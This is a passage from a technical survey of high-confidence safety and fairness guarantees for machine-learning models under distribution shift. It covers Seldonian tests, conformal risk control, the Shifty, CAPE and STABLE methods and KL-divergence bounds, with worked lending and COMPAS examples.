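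Suppose a model approves 45% of 1,000 held-out women and 50% of 1,000 held-out men. The ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the 80% rule. Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals of 40.3% to 49.7% for women and 45.3% to 54.7% for men. The lowest possible ratio is 0.403/0.547, or about 0.74, and the upper bound on g is +0.06, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men at the same approval rates, the lowest ratio would be about 0.85 and the model would pass.

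Hoeffding's inequality accounts for part of the conservatism, but t-test intervals would still give a lowest ratio of only 0.77. A standard approximate interval for the ratio itself would start at about 0.83, so the model would pass. Interval arithmetic gives a lower figure because it combines the bottom of the women's interval with the top of the men's, although the true rates are unlikely to be at those two extremes at once.

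Giguere gives an extreme example in which g is the sum of an average and its own negative, so g is always zero. But if the interval for the average is 0.4 to 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 because it treats the two terms as independent. Division can be worse. If the denominator's interval includes zero, the ratio gets an infinite range and the model cannot pass.

To check the method, Giguere drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 records each from data on 5,278 criminal offenders. The upper bounds were valid at least 95% of the time for all five fairness definitions he tried. For equalized odds, the bounds were well above the true value with both Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test. The method therefore met its guarantee but refused some safe models.

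### Hard constraints, penalties and chance constraints

**Hard constraints** restrict the search to models that the user has already declared safe. This works when the user understands the system well, such as when engineers design a controller that keeps a machine out of specified states. But the lender would have to list the models that flag at most 20% of women who would repay, which it cannot do without knowing the distribution.

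**Penalties**, or soft constraints, add a term to the loss, such as λ · g(θ), where λ sets the weight of safety relative to accuracy. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants from two equally large groups and used linear regression to predict their aptitude. The model's average errors for the two groups differed by 0.67 on a scale of roughly −3 to 3. More data would not have helped, because the most accurate line had the same gap. A penalty with λ of about 4.9 reduced the average gap to 0.1, but the researchers found this value by simulating many training sets from a distribution that a real user would not know. Even with a well-chosen λ, a model can have no gap in a small sample and a large one in the population.

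A designer can use a penalty to choose the candidate and then apply the held-out test. A poor choice of the penalty weight λ then lowers accuracy or causes refusals, but it doesn't make unsafe models more likely to pass.

**Chance constraints** look most like the Seldonian constraint:

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here W is a random circumstance, such as the environment in which a robot will operate, and the probability is over W for a fixed model θ. In the Seldonian constraint, the probability is over the training data. Standard chance-constrained methods require the user to know the distribution of W. Some variants need only samples from that distribution, or a set of distributions that includes it, but Thomas and colleagues found that these usually make strong assumptions about the form of the problem. They knew of none that could handle their job-applicant example.

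### High-confidence and average guarantees

**Conformal risk control** offers a different kind of promise. The developer uses a set of calibration cases to choose a setting λ̂, such as the score above which the lender flags an applicant, so that

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α

L is the loss on the next case and α is the limit. The average is over the next case and the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

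Conformal risk control requires less data than Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the lender calibrates its threshold on 100 women who would repay, again with a limit of 20% on the false-positive rate. Conformal risk control treats the unknown next case as if it had the maximum loss. The lender can then use a threshold that flags 19 of the 100 women, compared with 7 under Hoeffding's inequality. But if no two applicants have the same score, a little under half of all calibration sets would lead to a threshold whose actual false-positive rate is above 20%, even though the average rate across calibration sets stays within the limit.

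A high-confidence guarantee limits how often the rate exceeds 20% but not by how much. With δ = 0.05, the average rate could be as high as 24%, if the model flagged 20% of these women for 95% of training sets and all of them for the other 5%. Neither guarantee implies the other at the same limit. A developer can convert an average guarantee into a high-confidence one by setting α = δτ, because a non-negative quantity with an average of at most δτ exceeds τ with probability at most δ. For the lender, the average limit would be 1%.

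An average guarantee makes sense for a developer who recalibrates often and cares about total harm. A lender that trains one model and uses it for years relies on a single random training set, so it has more reason to want a high-confidence guarantee.

Ordinary conformal risk control assumes that changing the setting in one direction never increases the loss. Raising the lender's threshold satisfies this assumption, since it can only reduce how many people are flagged. Filtering a language model's medical claims may violate it, because a stricter filter can remove true claims and so increase the share that are false. Prinster and colleagues extend the guarantee to such cases. Their method starts with the safest setting and moves towards riskier ones, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. The proof requires the loss to be bounded and smooth, and the chosen setting to be stable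 when one calibration record changes. In their experiments on medical questions, the method controlled the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods and kept more of the true ones. Prinster and colleagues also use the method to limit how far a new policy can depart from a safe one.

### Safety in training and safety in deployment

Giguere and colleagues distinguish between two guarantees:

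**Property A:** Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

**Property B:** Pr(g′(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The average in g is over the training distribution P, while the average in g′ is over the deployment distribution Q. The data D come from P in both cases. The held-out test provides Property A, but users need Property B, which A does not imply.

Take the earlier example, in which the false-positive rate for women rises from 10% to 30% while inputs and labels keep the same distribution. If the lender's safety set contains 200 women who would repay and the model flags 20 of them, the upper bound is 18.7% and the model passes, even though it is unsafe in deployment. Adding more women to the safety set makes the model more likely to pass, so the probability of deploying an unsafe model approaches 1 instead of staying below 5%.

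The representations that Luo and colleagues studied have the same weakness. Their guarantee covers any model later trained on the representations, whatever label the model predicts, but it assumes that the joint distribution of the inputs and the sensitive attribute stays the same.

To get Property B, a designer can keep the same algorithm and replace U with an upper bound on g′(θc). If several deployment distributions are possible, the bound must hold for the worst of them. The designer therefore has to make some assumption about Q, because if Q could be anything, it might consist entirely of women whom the model wrongly flags, and any model that ever makes this mistake would fail. The 5% covers only sampling error, not the chance that the assumption about Q is wrong.

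What a developer can do depends on what the data contain:

| Where Z is recorded | Deployment data available | Assumption about the shift | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | No shift | Use the ordinary held-out test, since A and B are the same |
| Training | None | Only group proportions change, and the new ones are known or lie within known ranges | Reweight the groups and bound g′ for the worst proportions, as in the Shifty algorithms of Giguere and colleagues |
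| Training | None | Q is within a stated distance of P | Bound g′ for the worst distribution within that distance |
| Training | X | P(Y, Z given X) stays the same | Weight records by Q(X)/P(X) |
| Training and deployment | X and Z | P(Y given X, Z) stays the same | Weight records by Q(X, Z)/P(X, Z) |
| Training | X and Y | None about Z | Consider every possible link between Z and the other variables, which usually leads to No Solution Found |
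| Training and deployment | X, Y and Z | None, if the records come from Q | Run the held-out test on deployment records |
| Nowhere | X, or X and Y | Z has a stable link to recorded variables | Bound g′ at best, unless those variables determine Z |

The weighting methods also need overlap between training and deployment. A high-confidence guarantee requires an upper limit on the weights and a bound that accounts for error in estimating them.

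The table assumes that developers can use existing records to calculate the harm a new model would have caused. For a false-positive rate, they can run the new model on old applications. They cannot directly calculate how much hypoglycemia the new model would have caused, because the records show what happened after the dose the patient took, and the new model might have recommended a different one.

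## What can be guaranteed when only the proportions of known groups change?

Demographic shift is one of the simplest assumptions that can provide Property B, the guarantee for deployment. Under this assumption, the proportions of the groups T change, but everything inside each group stays the same. Giguere and colleagues used it to build Shifty, a family of algorithms that give a high-confidence fairness guarantee for deployment without using any deployment data during training.

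The assumptions are:

Q(X, Y, S | T) = P(X, Y, S | T)

Q(T) ≠ P(T)

The second line means only that a shift has happened. The first line restricts which shifts are allowed, and it is a strong condition. If T is the region where an applicant lives, southern applicants in deployment must match southern applicants in training in their distribution of credit records, their repayment rates and their proportion of women, and in how these are related. For a requirement about a dangerous event, the event indicator Z replaces S, and its distribution within each group must also stay the same.

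### The group that shifts and the group the requirement protects

The group variable T often differs from the protected attribute S. In his dissertation experiments, Giguere required models to treat male and female students fairly while the racial mix of the students changed. For the lender, S could be sex and T could be region.

If T and S are the same variable, many fairness requirements need no correction. The false-positive rate for women is an average over women who would repay. If the proportion of women rises but nothing changes within either sex, that average stays the same, and so does any comparison between women's rates and men's, such as the 80% rule. A lender that expects only this kind of change can rely on the ordinary held-out test for these requirements. A requirement that averages over everyone, such as a limit on the share of all patients harmed, can still fail, because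 one sex may be harmed more often than the other.

When T and S differ, changing the groups' proportions can change which women apply. If more applications come from the south, and the model makes more mistakes about southern women, the false-positive rate for women rises even though nothing has changed in either region.

### Deriving the weight

For a fixed model, the harm measure H and the conditioning event ξ depend only on a person's X, Y, S and T. Within a group, therefore, both behave the same way in deployment as in training. If a prime marks the deployment version of a quantity, the derivation starts by splitting the deployment average by group:

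E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] · Pr(T′ = t | ξ′)

The average harm within each group has not changed, so the training value can replace it:

E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ E[H | ξ, T = t] · Pr(T′ = t | ξ′)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(T = t | ξ) turns this into a weighted average over the training distribution:

E[H′ | ξ′] = E[φ(T) · H | ξ], where φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) / Pr(T = t | ξ)

The weight φ(t) compares a group's share of the *relevant* cases before and after the shift. For the lender, it would be the southern share of women who would repay. A lender is more likely to know the southern share of all applicants. Bayes' rule connects the two:

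Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) = Pr(ξ | T = t) · Pr(T′ = t) / Pr(ξ′)

The same rule without the primes gives Pr(T = t | ξ). When one expression is divided by the other, Pr(ξ | T = t) cancels, which leaves a form that the lender can compute:

φ(t) = [Pr(T′ = t) / Pr(T = t)] · [Pr(ξ) / Pr(ξ′)]

with Pr(ξ′) = Σₜ Pr(ξ | T = t) · Pr(T′ = t)

The new population shares Pr(T′ = t) have to come from outside the training data, for example from a census or a business plan. The training data can supply estimates of everything else.

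Suppose that 80% of the lender's training applicants live in region a, the north, and 20% in region b, the south. In deployment the shares will be 40% and 60%. Women who would repay make up half of northern applicants and a quarter of southern ones. The model flags 10% of these women in the north and 40% in the south. For 1,000 applicants in each setting, the numbers are:

| | Training, north | Training, south | Deployment, north | Deployment, south |
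|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Women who would repay | 400 | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The false-positive rate for women rises from 60/450, or 13.3%, to 80/350, or 22.9%, which is over the limit of 20%.

The obvious weight, the ratio of population shares Pr(T′ = t)/Pr(T = t), gives too low a rate. The ratio is 0.5 for the north and 3 for the south, so the 40 flagged northern women count as 20 and the 20 flagged southern women count as 60. The total of 80 is correct, but averaging over the training records divides it by 450, the number of relevant women in training, instead of 350, the number in deployment. The result is 17.8%, and the lender would approve an unsafe model.

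Multiplying the weights by Pr(ξ)/Pr(ξ′) corrects this. The factor is 0.45/0.35, or about 1.29, which raises the weights to 0.64 and 3.86 and makes the weighted average 22.9%. The factor equals 1 when ξ is always true or is equally common in every group, so the simpler weight is enough in those cases. If the growing group contained more relevant cases than the shrinking one, the simpler weight would be too large, and some safe models would be rejected.

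### How Shifty uses the weight

Shifty keeps the held-out safety test and replaces its upper bound on g(θ) with one on the deployment value g′(θ). Giguere developed versions based on Hoeffding's inequality and on Student's t-test, both for when the user knows the new proportions exactly and for when the user knows only that they lie within certain limits.

With known proportions, the algorithm multiplies the harm in each relevant record by φ(t) before averaging. If H lies between 0 and 1, the weighted harm can be as large as the largest weight, φmax, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion:

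U = (average of φ(T) · H over the m relevant held-out records) + φmax · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) − τ

The number of records needed therefore grows with the square of the largest weight. Without a shift, Model B, which flags 16% of women who would repay, needed about 940 relevant records to pass. With a largest weight of 3.86, a model with a 16% deployment rate needs about 13,900.

When the user knows only a range for each proportion, the bound has to hold for the worst mix in the range. If q is the southern share of applicants, the false-positive rate for women in the example is

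(0.05 + 0.05q) / (0.5 − 0.25q)

which reaches 20% when q is exactly one half. Leaving sampling error aside, a lender that can promise a southern share between 20% and 45% can use the model, and one that can only promise 20% to 60% cannot. If the share could be anything, the requirement would have to hold in every region separately, and the model would fail because it flags 40% of southern women who would repay.

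In this example the worst case is at the end of the range, because the rate rises steadily with q. The gap between two rates, however, can be largest somewhere between the extremes. For example, a model might treat women and men identically within each region, flagging none of the northern applicants who would repay and 40% of the southern ones. Suppose women who would repay make up 10% of northern applicants and 50% of southern ones, and the figures are reversed for men. If everyone applies from one region, the two sexes have the same false-positive rate. If half apply from each, the rate is 33% for women and 7% for men. An algorithm that checked only the two extremes would miss this gap, so it has to search the whole range for a requirement like this. If a numerical search misses the worst mix, the bound will be too low.

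### The experiments

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult Census data, which cover 48,842 people, and on the Brazilian student records that Thomas and colleagues used. They set δ = 0.05 and ran 25 trials per setting. They report that Shifty's models avoided bias under demographic shift and that models from existing methods did not.

In his dissertation, Giguere applied five definitions of fairness between the sexes to the student data. Disparate impact and demographic parity concern how often each sex receives a favourable prediction, while equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality concern error rates. He compared the new algorithms with ordinary Seldonian ones, which assume that nothing changes, and allowed antagonistic shifts in racial mix, meaning shifts chosen to make the models fail. Under all five definitions, the guarantees of the ordinary algorithms failed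 after the shift, while those of the new algorithms held.

For disparate impact, the new algorithms' protection made them less accurate than the ordinary algorithms, and they needed more data before they would return a model. For demographic parity, the t-test version needed about as much data as the ordinary algorithms. The size of these drawbacks thus depends on the requirement as well as on the shift.

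In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues tried to reproduce the work using the original code with small adjustments. They summarise the original claim as high-confidence fairness "without a loss in model performance, given enough training data." More data should remove the performance loss that comes from wide margins. It cannot always remove the rest, because requiring fairness under many group mixes is a tighter constraint than requiring it under one, and the most accurate model may violate it.

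Twenty-five trials are also too few to confirm that a failure rate is at most 5%. If an algorithm returned no unfair model in any of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence, because an algorithm that fails 11.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 25 (0.887^25 ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 trials without a failure. Good results across many settings add to the evidence, but if the settings share data, they add less than the same number of independent trials would.

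No Solution Found never counts as a failure, so an algorithm that returned it in 20 of 25 trials and fair models in the other five would have a failure rate of zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

The t-test version requires the average of the weighted harms to be roughly normally distributed, which large weights make less likely. Suppose the lender tests the unsafe model from the example on 45 held-out women who would repay. On average, the model flags only two southern women among them, each with a weight of 3.86. About 13% of samples contain none, and in those samples the weighted average and its variance are both small. The t-test then adds a narrow margin to an average that is far too low, so the model nearly always passes. The test therefore approves the unsafe model about 13% of the time, although δ sets the limit at 5%. With 450 women, a sample without any flagged southern women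 would be extremely rare. Hoeffding's inequality is valid even for the small sample, but its margin would be 70 percentage points, so no model could pass.

φ can also be wrong, because the lender has to estimate Pr(ξ | T = t). In a training sample of 200 southern applicants, women who would repay could by chance make up 31% when their true share is 25%. The factor Pr(ξ)/Pr(ξ′) would then be 1.20 instead of 1.29, and an otherwise accurate calculation would put the false-positive rate at 21.3% instead of 22.9%. A designer can account for this error by reserving part of δ for confidence intervals on the estimated quantities. Alternatively, the designer can weight by the simple ratio of population shares and divide the weighted number of flagged women by the weighted number of relevant women. Interval methods for ratios then apply, but the bounds are wider.

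Reweighting cannot help with a group that is missing from the training data, such as applicants from a region where the lender has never worked. If the group will be small, the lender can still bound the overall rate by assuming that the model flags everyone in it. For example, if women in the new region will make up at most 5% of the women who would repay, the overall rate stays within 20% as long as the rate for the others is at most about 15.8%.

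The assumption that nothing changes within a group is harder to defend. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, most real-world shifts are compound, meaning that several parts of the distribution change together. The survey also calls any change in the proportions of a sensitive attribute a "demographic shift", even if the distribution within each group also changes.

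Criminal records from Broward County, Florida, show how badly the assumption can fail. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020) compared records from 2013 and 2014 in COMPAS, a data set used to study predictions of reoffending. Black defendants made up 59.7% of the 2013 records and 60.9% of the 2014 records, but the recorded reoffending rate rose from 33% to 64% among white defendants and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants. If T were race, reweighting by the ratios of population shares (0.97 for white defendants and 1.02 for Black defendants) would change almost nothing. A jump that large within a year may be partly due to how the records were collected, but a developer's training data can have the same flaw.

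Experiments that simulate a shift by changing only the group proportions cannot test the assumption that the distribution within each group stays the same, because they hold it fixed. Smaller groups can make the assumption more plausible, since region and age together may capture a change that region alone would miss. But each added variable leaves fewer records per group and usually increases the largest weight, so the algorithm refuses more often.

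### When label frequencies change within groups

Biswas and Mukherjee start from the kind of change in the Florida records. They assume that each group's label frequencies can change by a different amount, while people with the same label in the same group keep the same distribution of inputs:

Q(Y | S) ≠ P(Y | S), while Q(X | Y, S) = P(X | Y, S)

This is label shift (also called prior probability shift) within each group. It is also a demographic shift if T is the pair of label and protected attribute, which gives four groups whose proportions change, including Black reoffenders and white non-reoffenders. Shifty's weights would apply if a user could state the new proportions. However, a fixed model's false-positive rate for each race cannot change, as under the stricter definition of label shift discussed earlier. Its accuracy can change, and so can the relation between how often the model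 predicts reoffending and how often people reoffend.

Biswas and Mukherjee use a fairness measure about that relation, **proportional equality**. If group 1 reoffends twice as often as group 0, the model should predict reoffending twice as often for group 1. The measure is

| ρ₁/ρ₀ − ρ̂₁/ρ̂₀ |

where ρ is the share of a group that truly has the positive label and ρ̂ is the share that the model predicts to have it. Zero is best.

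The CAPE method trains a set of classifiers for each group, each on a sample with a different share of positive labels (5% to 95% in the experiments). When new, unlabelled cases arrive, CAPE estimates the share of positives in each group. One way is to use the calculation that recovered the frequency of a disease from a model's alarm rate, applied to each group separately. For each group, CAPE then picks the classifier whose share of positive predictions is closest to the estimate.

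A theorem shows that the final predicted share of positives is within δ₁ + δ₂ + ε/2 of the true share if three conditions hold: the estimated share is within δ₁ of the truth, each classifier's share of positive predictions is within δ₂ of the share in its training sample, and the training shares are ε apart. Here δ₁ and δ₂ are sizes of error, not probabilities of failure. Accurate classifiers would tend to break the condition on δ₂, because one trained on a sample with 5% positives would not keep predicting 5% when 60% of new cases were positive. The proof needs this condition only for the classifier trained at the share closest to the estimate, which is more reasonable. Either way, the user has no confidence level for the result, and CAPE does not return No Solution Found.

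Biswas and Mukherjee trained on 4,278 COMPAS records from 2013 and tested on 1,809 from 2014. Each cell in the table gives the figure for white defendants, then the one for Black defendants.

| | Accuracy-maximising classifier | CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% / 68% | 64% / 69% |
| Predicted to reoffend (truth: 64% / 71%) | 28% / 54% | 61% / 62% |
| False-negative rate | 63% / 34% | 30% / 28% |
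| False-positive rate | 13% / 26% | 46% / 38% |

CAPE reduced the proportional-equality measure from 0.376 to 0.082 and was more accurate for both groups, but it also more than tripled the false-positive rate for white defendants. CAPE would have violated a limit of 20% on the share of non-reoffenders flagged in that group, which the older classifier would have met. An existing method with an even better score, 0.056, wrongly flagged more than 90% of non-reoffenders in both groups.

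CAPE also needs a batch of deployment cases, with each person's group recorded, before it makes predictions. When it handled defendants one at a time, the proportional-equality measure rose to 0.119 and it predicted reoffending for only 45% of white defendants. Shifty needs no deployment cases, but its user must commit in advance to a range of proportions. A hospital that receives hundreds of unlabelled records a day could reasonably prefer CAPE's requirement, at least if its goal is proportional equality.

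### Stability over a range of mixes

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, turn the problem round. They define a model as fair if its predictions stay stable when the proportions of the protected groups change. For demographic parity, the assumption is a demographic shift in which T and S are the same variable. If the model approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, and π is group 1's share of the population, the overall approval rate is

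Φ(π) = r₀ + π · (r₁ − r₀)

The overall approval rate is a straight line in π, the proportion of people in group 1. In the paper's example, a model approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1. The size of the slope equals the demographic-parity gap, here 40 percentage points, so the line is flat exactly when the two groups have equal approval rates.

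A similar result holds for equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups. In this case, the shift changes the groups' proportions only among people with a positive label. As in Biswas and Mukherjee's setting, the inputs keep the same distribution within each combination of label and group.

The gap r₁ − r₀ does not depend on π. A model that satisfies demographic parity in training therefore satisfies it under every mix, with or without a new method. What can drift is the overall approval rate, and Taturyan and colleagues add a requirement that it stay close to a target t. They choose a distribution Π of possible mixes and limit the average squared distance from the target:

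E[(Φ(π) − t)²] ≤ d

The left side equals the variance of Φ(π) plus the squared distance between its mean and t, so if d is small, the line must be both nearly flat and close to the target.

If Π is uniform between 10% and 90% and d = 0.0004, the theory keeps the overall approval rate within 2 percentage points of the target when the groups are equally large, and within 5.5 points at either end of the range, sampling error aside. The gap between the groups' approval rates is at most 8.7 points. These limits hold for all mixes in the range at once, so the user does not have to know which one will occur. Shifty's interval version does not require this either. The main difference is that Shifty can protect women's false-positive rate while the regional mix changes, whereas the method of Taturyan and colleagues stabilises the overall approval rate while the proportion of women itself changes.

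The method, called STABLE, draws several possible mixes from Π and trains one model for each by reweighting the training data. It then looks for the weighted average of these models that satisfies the constraint with the least loss. To keep the problem easy to solve, it minimises the average of the models' separate losses, which is never smaller than the loss of the averaged model. The resulting model can lose some accuracy.

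STABLE also includes two constant models in the mixture, one that always approves and one that never does. Combining them gives every applicant the same chance t of approval, which satisfies the constraint exactly, so the algorithm can always return a model that meets it. For a lender, though, approving applicants at random would probably be a worse fallback than its existing procedure. The theorem's bounds include terms for sampling error that shrink as the data grow, but STABLE does not require the finished model to pass a test on held-out data.

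Knowing which groups will shift makes these guarantees much stronger. Taturyan and colleagues calculate how large a shift a method without named groups would have to allow for to cover the same range of group proportions. They find that such a method would also have to allow for arbitrary changes within the groups.

In experiments on the Adult and COMPAS data, STABLE kept the overall rate closest to the target in every setting. The baselines included Shifty, as well as a standard method for training under fairness constraints and a method that adjusts predictions after training. The comparison somewhat favours STABLE because its objective includes the target, and another method could be perfectly fair and still have an overall rate far from it. Results on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness were mixed. STABLE did better than the two standard fairness methods on COMPAS, but on Adult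 it lost more accuracy than the others when the demographic-parity requirement was strict. For equal opportunity on Adult, all the methods were within half a percentage point of one another in accuracy.

To test a shift they had not simulated, Taturyan and colleagues also trained models on census data from California and evaluated them in 11 other states with different racial mixes. STABLE again stayed closest to the target in every state, while the two standard fairness methods approved fewer people in states with a higher proportion of white residents. STABLE's rate also varied somewhat across the states. Taturyan and colleagues connect this to a mismatch with their assumption, since residents of the same racial group can differ between states.

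## What can be guaranteed when the shift is only known to be small?

Developers cannot always name the groups whose proportions will change. Giguere gives the example of an image-recognition system that runs on different cameras after deployment, which alters the images in ways that are hard to describe. A developer may still be willing to assume a limit on how much deployment will differ from training. This assumption can cover changes in X, Y and Z together, including shifts that leave inputs and labels unchanged.

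### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The measure Giguere uses is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over deployment cases:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(X, Y, Z) / P(X, Y, Z))]

The divergence between the deployment and training distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if deployment includes a kind of case that could not occur in training, so a finite limit on it assumes overlap. The limit, ε, is the largest shift allowed.

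In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants who would repay, in which the false-positive rate for women tripled, the importance weights were 3 for flagged women, 0.78 for unflagged women, 0.5 for flagged men and 1.06 for unflagged men. Averaging their logarithms over the deployment cases gives

0.06 · log 3 + 0.14 · log 0.78 + 0.04 · log 0.5 + 0.76 · log 1.06 ≈ 0.044

A lender that had allowed for a KL divergence of 0.05 among repayers would therefore have allowed for this shift, which neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption covers.

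### From a budget to a harm rate

For any positive number c, rewriting an average over P as an average over Q gives

E_P[exp(cH)] ≥ E_Q[exp(cH − log(Q/P))]

The two sides are equal if every case that can occur in training can also occur in deployment. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log E_P[exp(cH)] ≥ c · E_Q[H] − KL(Q‖P)

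Rearranging, and using the assumption that KL(Q‖P) is at most ε, gives an upper limit on the deployed harm:

E_Q[H] ≤ (log E_P[exp(cH)] + ε) / c

This holds for every positive c, so the developer can use whichever c gives the lowest limit.

Theorem 4.1.1 in Giguere's dissertation is the same result in a different form. It bounds the change in the average, E_Q[H] − E_P[H], and replaces H on the right-hand side with H − E_P[H]. This replacement lowers the logarithm by c · E_P[H], which becomes E_P[H] after dividing by c. Adding E_P[H] to both sides gives the formula above.

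Suppose a model causes harm in 10% of cases in training and the budget is 0.05. H is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, so E_P[exp(cH)] = 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(c). The limit on the harm rate is 22.6% with c = 0.5, 27.2% with c = 2, and 20.7% with the best value, c ≈ 0.85. No method could guarantee a lower limit than 20.7% under this assumption, because the harm rate does reach 20.7% if harmful cases become 2.07 times as common and the harmless cases keep their relative frequencies.

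The requirement is much stricter for rare harms. If the tolerance is 1% and the budget is still 0.05, the harm rate in training must be below about 1 in 40,000, because an event that rare can become 400 times as common while adding little to the KL divergence. Showing that the training rate is this low would take about 120,000 harmless records, whereas 299 were enough to show a harm rate below 1% without a shift.

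### Requirements that apply to only some cases

For a requirement with a conditioning event ξ, such as "a woman who would repay", the KL divergence splits into three parts:

KL(Q‖P) = (divergence between the shares Q(ξ) and P(ξ)) + Q(ξ) · (divergence inside ξ) + (1 − Q(ξ)) · (divergence outside ξ)

None of the parts can be negative, so the divergence inside ξ is at most ε/Q(ξ). A small shift in the whole population can therefore be a large shift within a small group. The table starts from a harm rate of 10% in ξ and a joint budget of 0.05.

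| Share of deployment cases in ξ | Budget inside ξ | Highest possible harm rate in ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 26% |
| 15% | 0.33 | 41% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 69% |
| 1% | 5.0 | 100% |

The limit reaches 100% once the budget inside ξ is log 10, or about 2.3, because that is the divergence when every case in ξ becomes harmful. With a joint budget of 0.05, this happens for any group below about 2.2% of cases. For example, 1,000 of 100,000 applicants might be women who would repay. If the model wrongly flags 100 of them in training and all 1,000 in deployment, and nothing else changes, the joint KL divergence is only 0.023.

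The table applies when a group's share of deployment cases is known. If that share can also change, the worst case is slightly worse. For a group that makes up 15% of training cases, the highest possible harm rate increases from 41% to about 44%, because the group can shrink while its harm rate rises.

A developer who doesn't know Q(ξ) can apply the bound to a quantity that equals H − τ for cases in ξ and 0 for all others. The average of this quantity is positive exactly when the model is unsafe. With this method, a model with a 10% rate stays within a 20% limit for joint budgets up to about 0.0065 if the group makes up 15% of training cases, or up to about 0.0004 if the group makes up 1%.

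Giguere suggests that users with conditional requirements instead state a budget for the conditional distributions. With a budget of 0.05 among women who would repay, the limit is 20.7% no matter how few of them there are. But the lender then needs a reason to believe that this group will change little, since it can change a lot even when the two whole populations are close.

### The dissertation's algorithms

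The bound requires the average of exp(cH) in training, which developers can only estimate. Giguere first assumes that H takes a limited number of values. In his example of a self-driving car, the sensor data are too complicated to model, but H only records whether the car is near the edge of the road. The algorithm then calculates an ordinary upper confidence bound on the average harm in training. It considers every distribution of H whose average is no higher than that bound, and uses the one that gives the highest limit after the shift. If the confidence bound fails with probability at most δ, so does the final limit, provided the budget is right.

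For a yes-or-no harm, the algorithm can replace the training rate with its upper confidence bound. When H has more values, the algorithm alternates between searching for the best c and searching for the worst training distribution. A poor choice of c makes the limit too high, but missing the worst training distribution can make it too low and so break the guarantee.

Suppose the lender allows a budget of 0.05 among women who would repay and keeps its usual 20% limit on the false positive rate. A model then passes only if the upper confidence bound on its false positive rate in training is at most 9.5%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a model that flags 5% of the held-out women needs about 730 of them to pass, compared with 67 if nothing changes after deployment. A model whose true false positive rate in training is 10% would fail even with unlimited data.

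Giguere acknowledges that many users would find a KL budget hard to choose. He suggests that they instead state a factor λ such that no event will be more than λ times as common in deployment as in training. The logarithm of the importance weight then never exceeds log λ, so neither does its average, which is the KL divergence.

His example is a lender that expects applicants to be at most twice as likely to default. However, the factor must hold for every event, and a limit on defaults does not limit how common wrongly flagged women become. Even when the factor does hold for every event, converting it to a KL budget discards most of the information. With λ = 1.2, a harm rate of 10% can rise to at most 12%, but the corresponding KL budget of 0.182 allows it to reach 32%.

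The factor also has the same problem with small groups. If λ = 1.2 applies to the joint distribution, any group that makes up less than one sixth of the training cases could disappear in deployment, because the remaining cases could each become 1.2 times as common and fill the gap. Women who would repay make up 15% of the lender's applicants, so the deployment population could be one in which the model wrongly flags every woman who would repay.

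Giguere tested the algorithms on the student data, using three definitions of fairness between the sexes: demographic parity, disparate impact, and a limit of 0.1 on the difference in false-positive rates. For each model returned, he searched for the deployment distribution that made it as unfair as possible without making any student record more than 1.2 times as common. The ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned models that were safe in training but often unsafe after the shift. The new algorithms consistently returned models that were safe both in training and after the shift.

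This is good evidence against the ordinary algorithms but a less exact test of the new bound. The factor of 1.2 applied to the joint distribution, while the fairness definitions average over one sex at a time. If half of the students are women, an event among women could become up to 1.5 times as common, which corresponds to a KL budget of 0.41. An algorithm that used a budget of 0.182 for each sex would not have a formal guarantee against all such shifts. It might still remain fair under them because the conversion from λ is so loose. A rate of 10% would rise to at most 15%, well below the 32% that the algorithm allows for.

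The new algorithms were less accurate than the ordinary ones and needed more data before they returned a model, though Giguere did not find the extra data prohibitive. He used full knowledge of the population to estimate the highest accuracy a linear model could achieve under each requirement. For general shift, requiring safety after the shift barely lowered this maximum in all but one experiment, so accurate and robust models existed, but the algorithms could not find them or show that they were safe. For demographic shift, the requirement usually lowered the maximum by about five percentage points. Giguere expects more data to narrow the gap under general shift. Using the limit λ · E_P[H] directly might also help, because it removes the loss from the conversion.

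### Separate budgets for each group

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, set a separate limit on how far each group's distribution can shift, so a shift among men does not change the limit for women. (This is not the Chen who introduced sparse joint shift.) They define the general bound as the largest unfairness that any deployment distribution can produce while every group stays within its limit. The definition works with many measures of unfairness and of shift, but the maximum can be difficult to calculate, so they derive simpler formulas for particular cases.

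The first is for **demographic parity under covariate shift**. If a model approves a share β of a group, and w(x) is the importance weight of input x within that group, then the group's approval rate changes by exactly the covariance between w(x) and the approval decision. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For two groups, this gives

gap in deployment ≤ gap in training + Σ √(β(1 − β) · Var(w))

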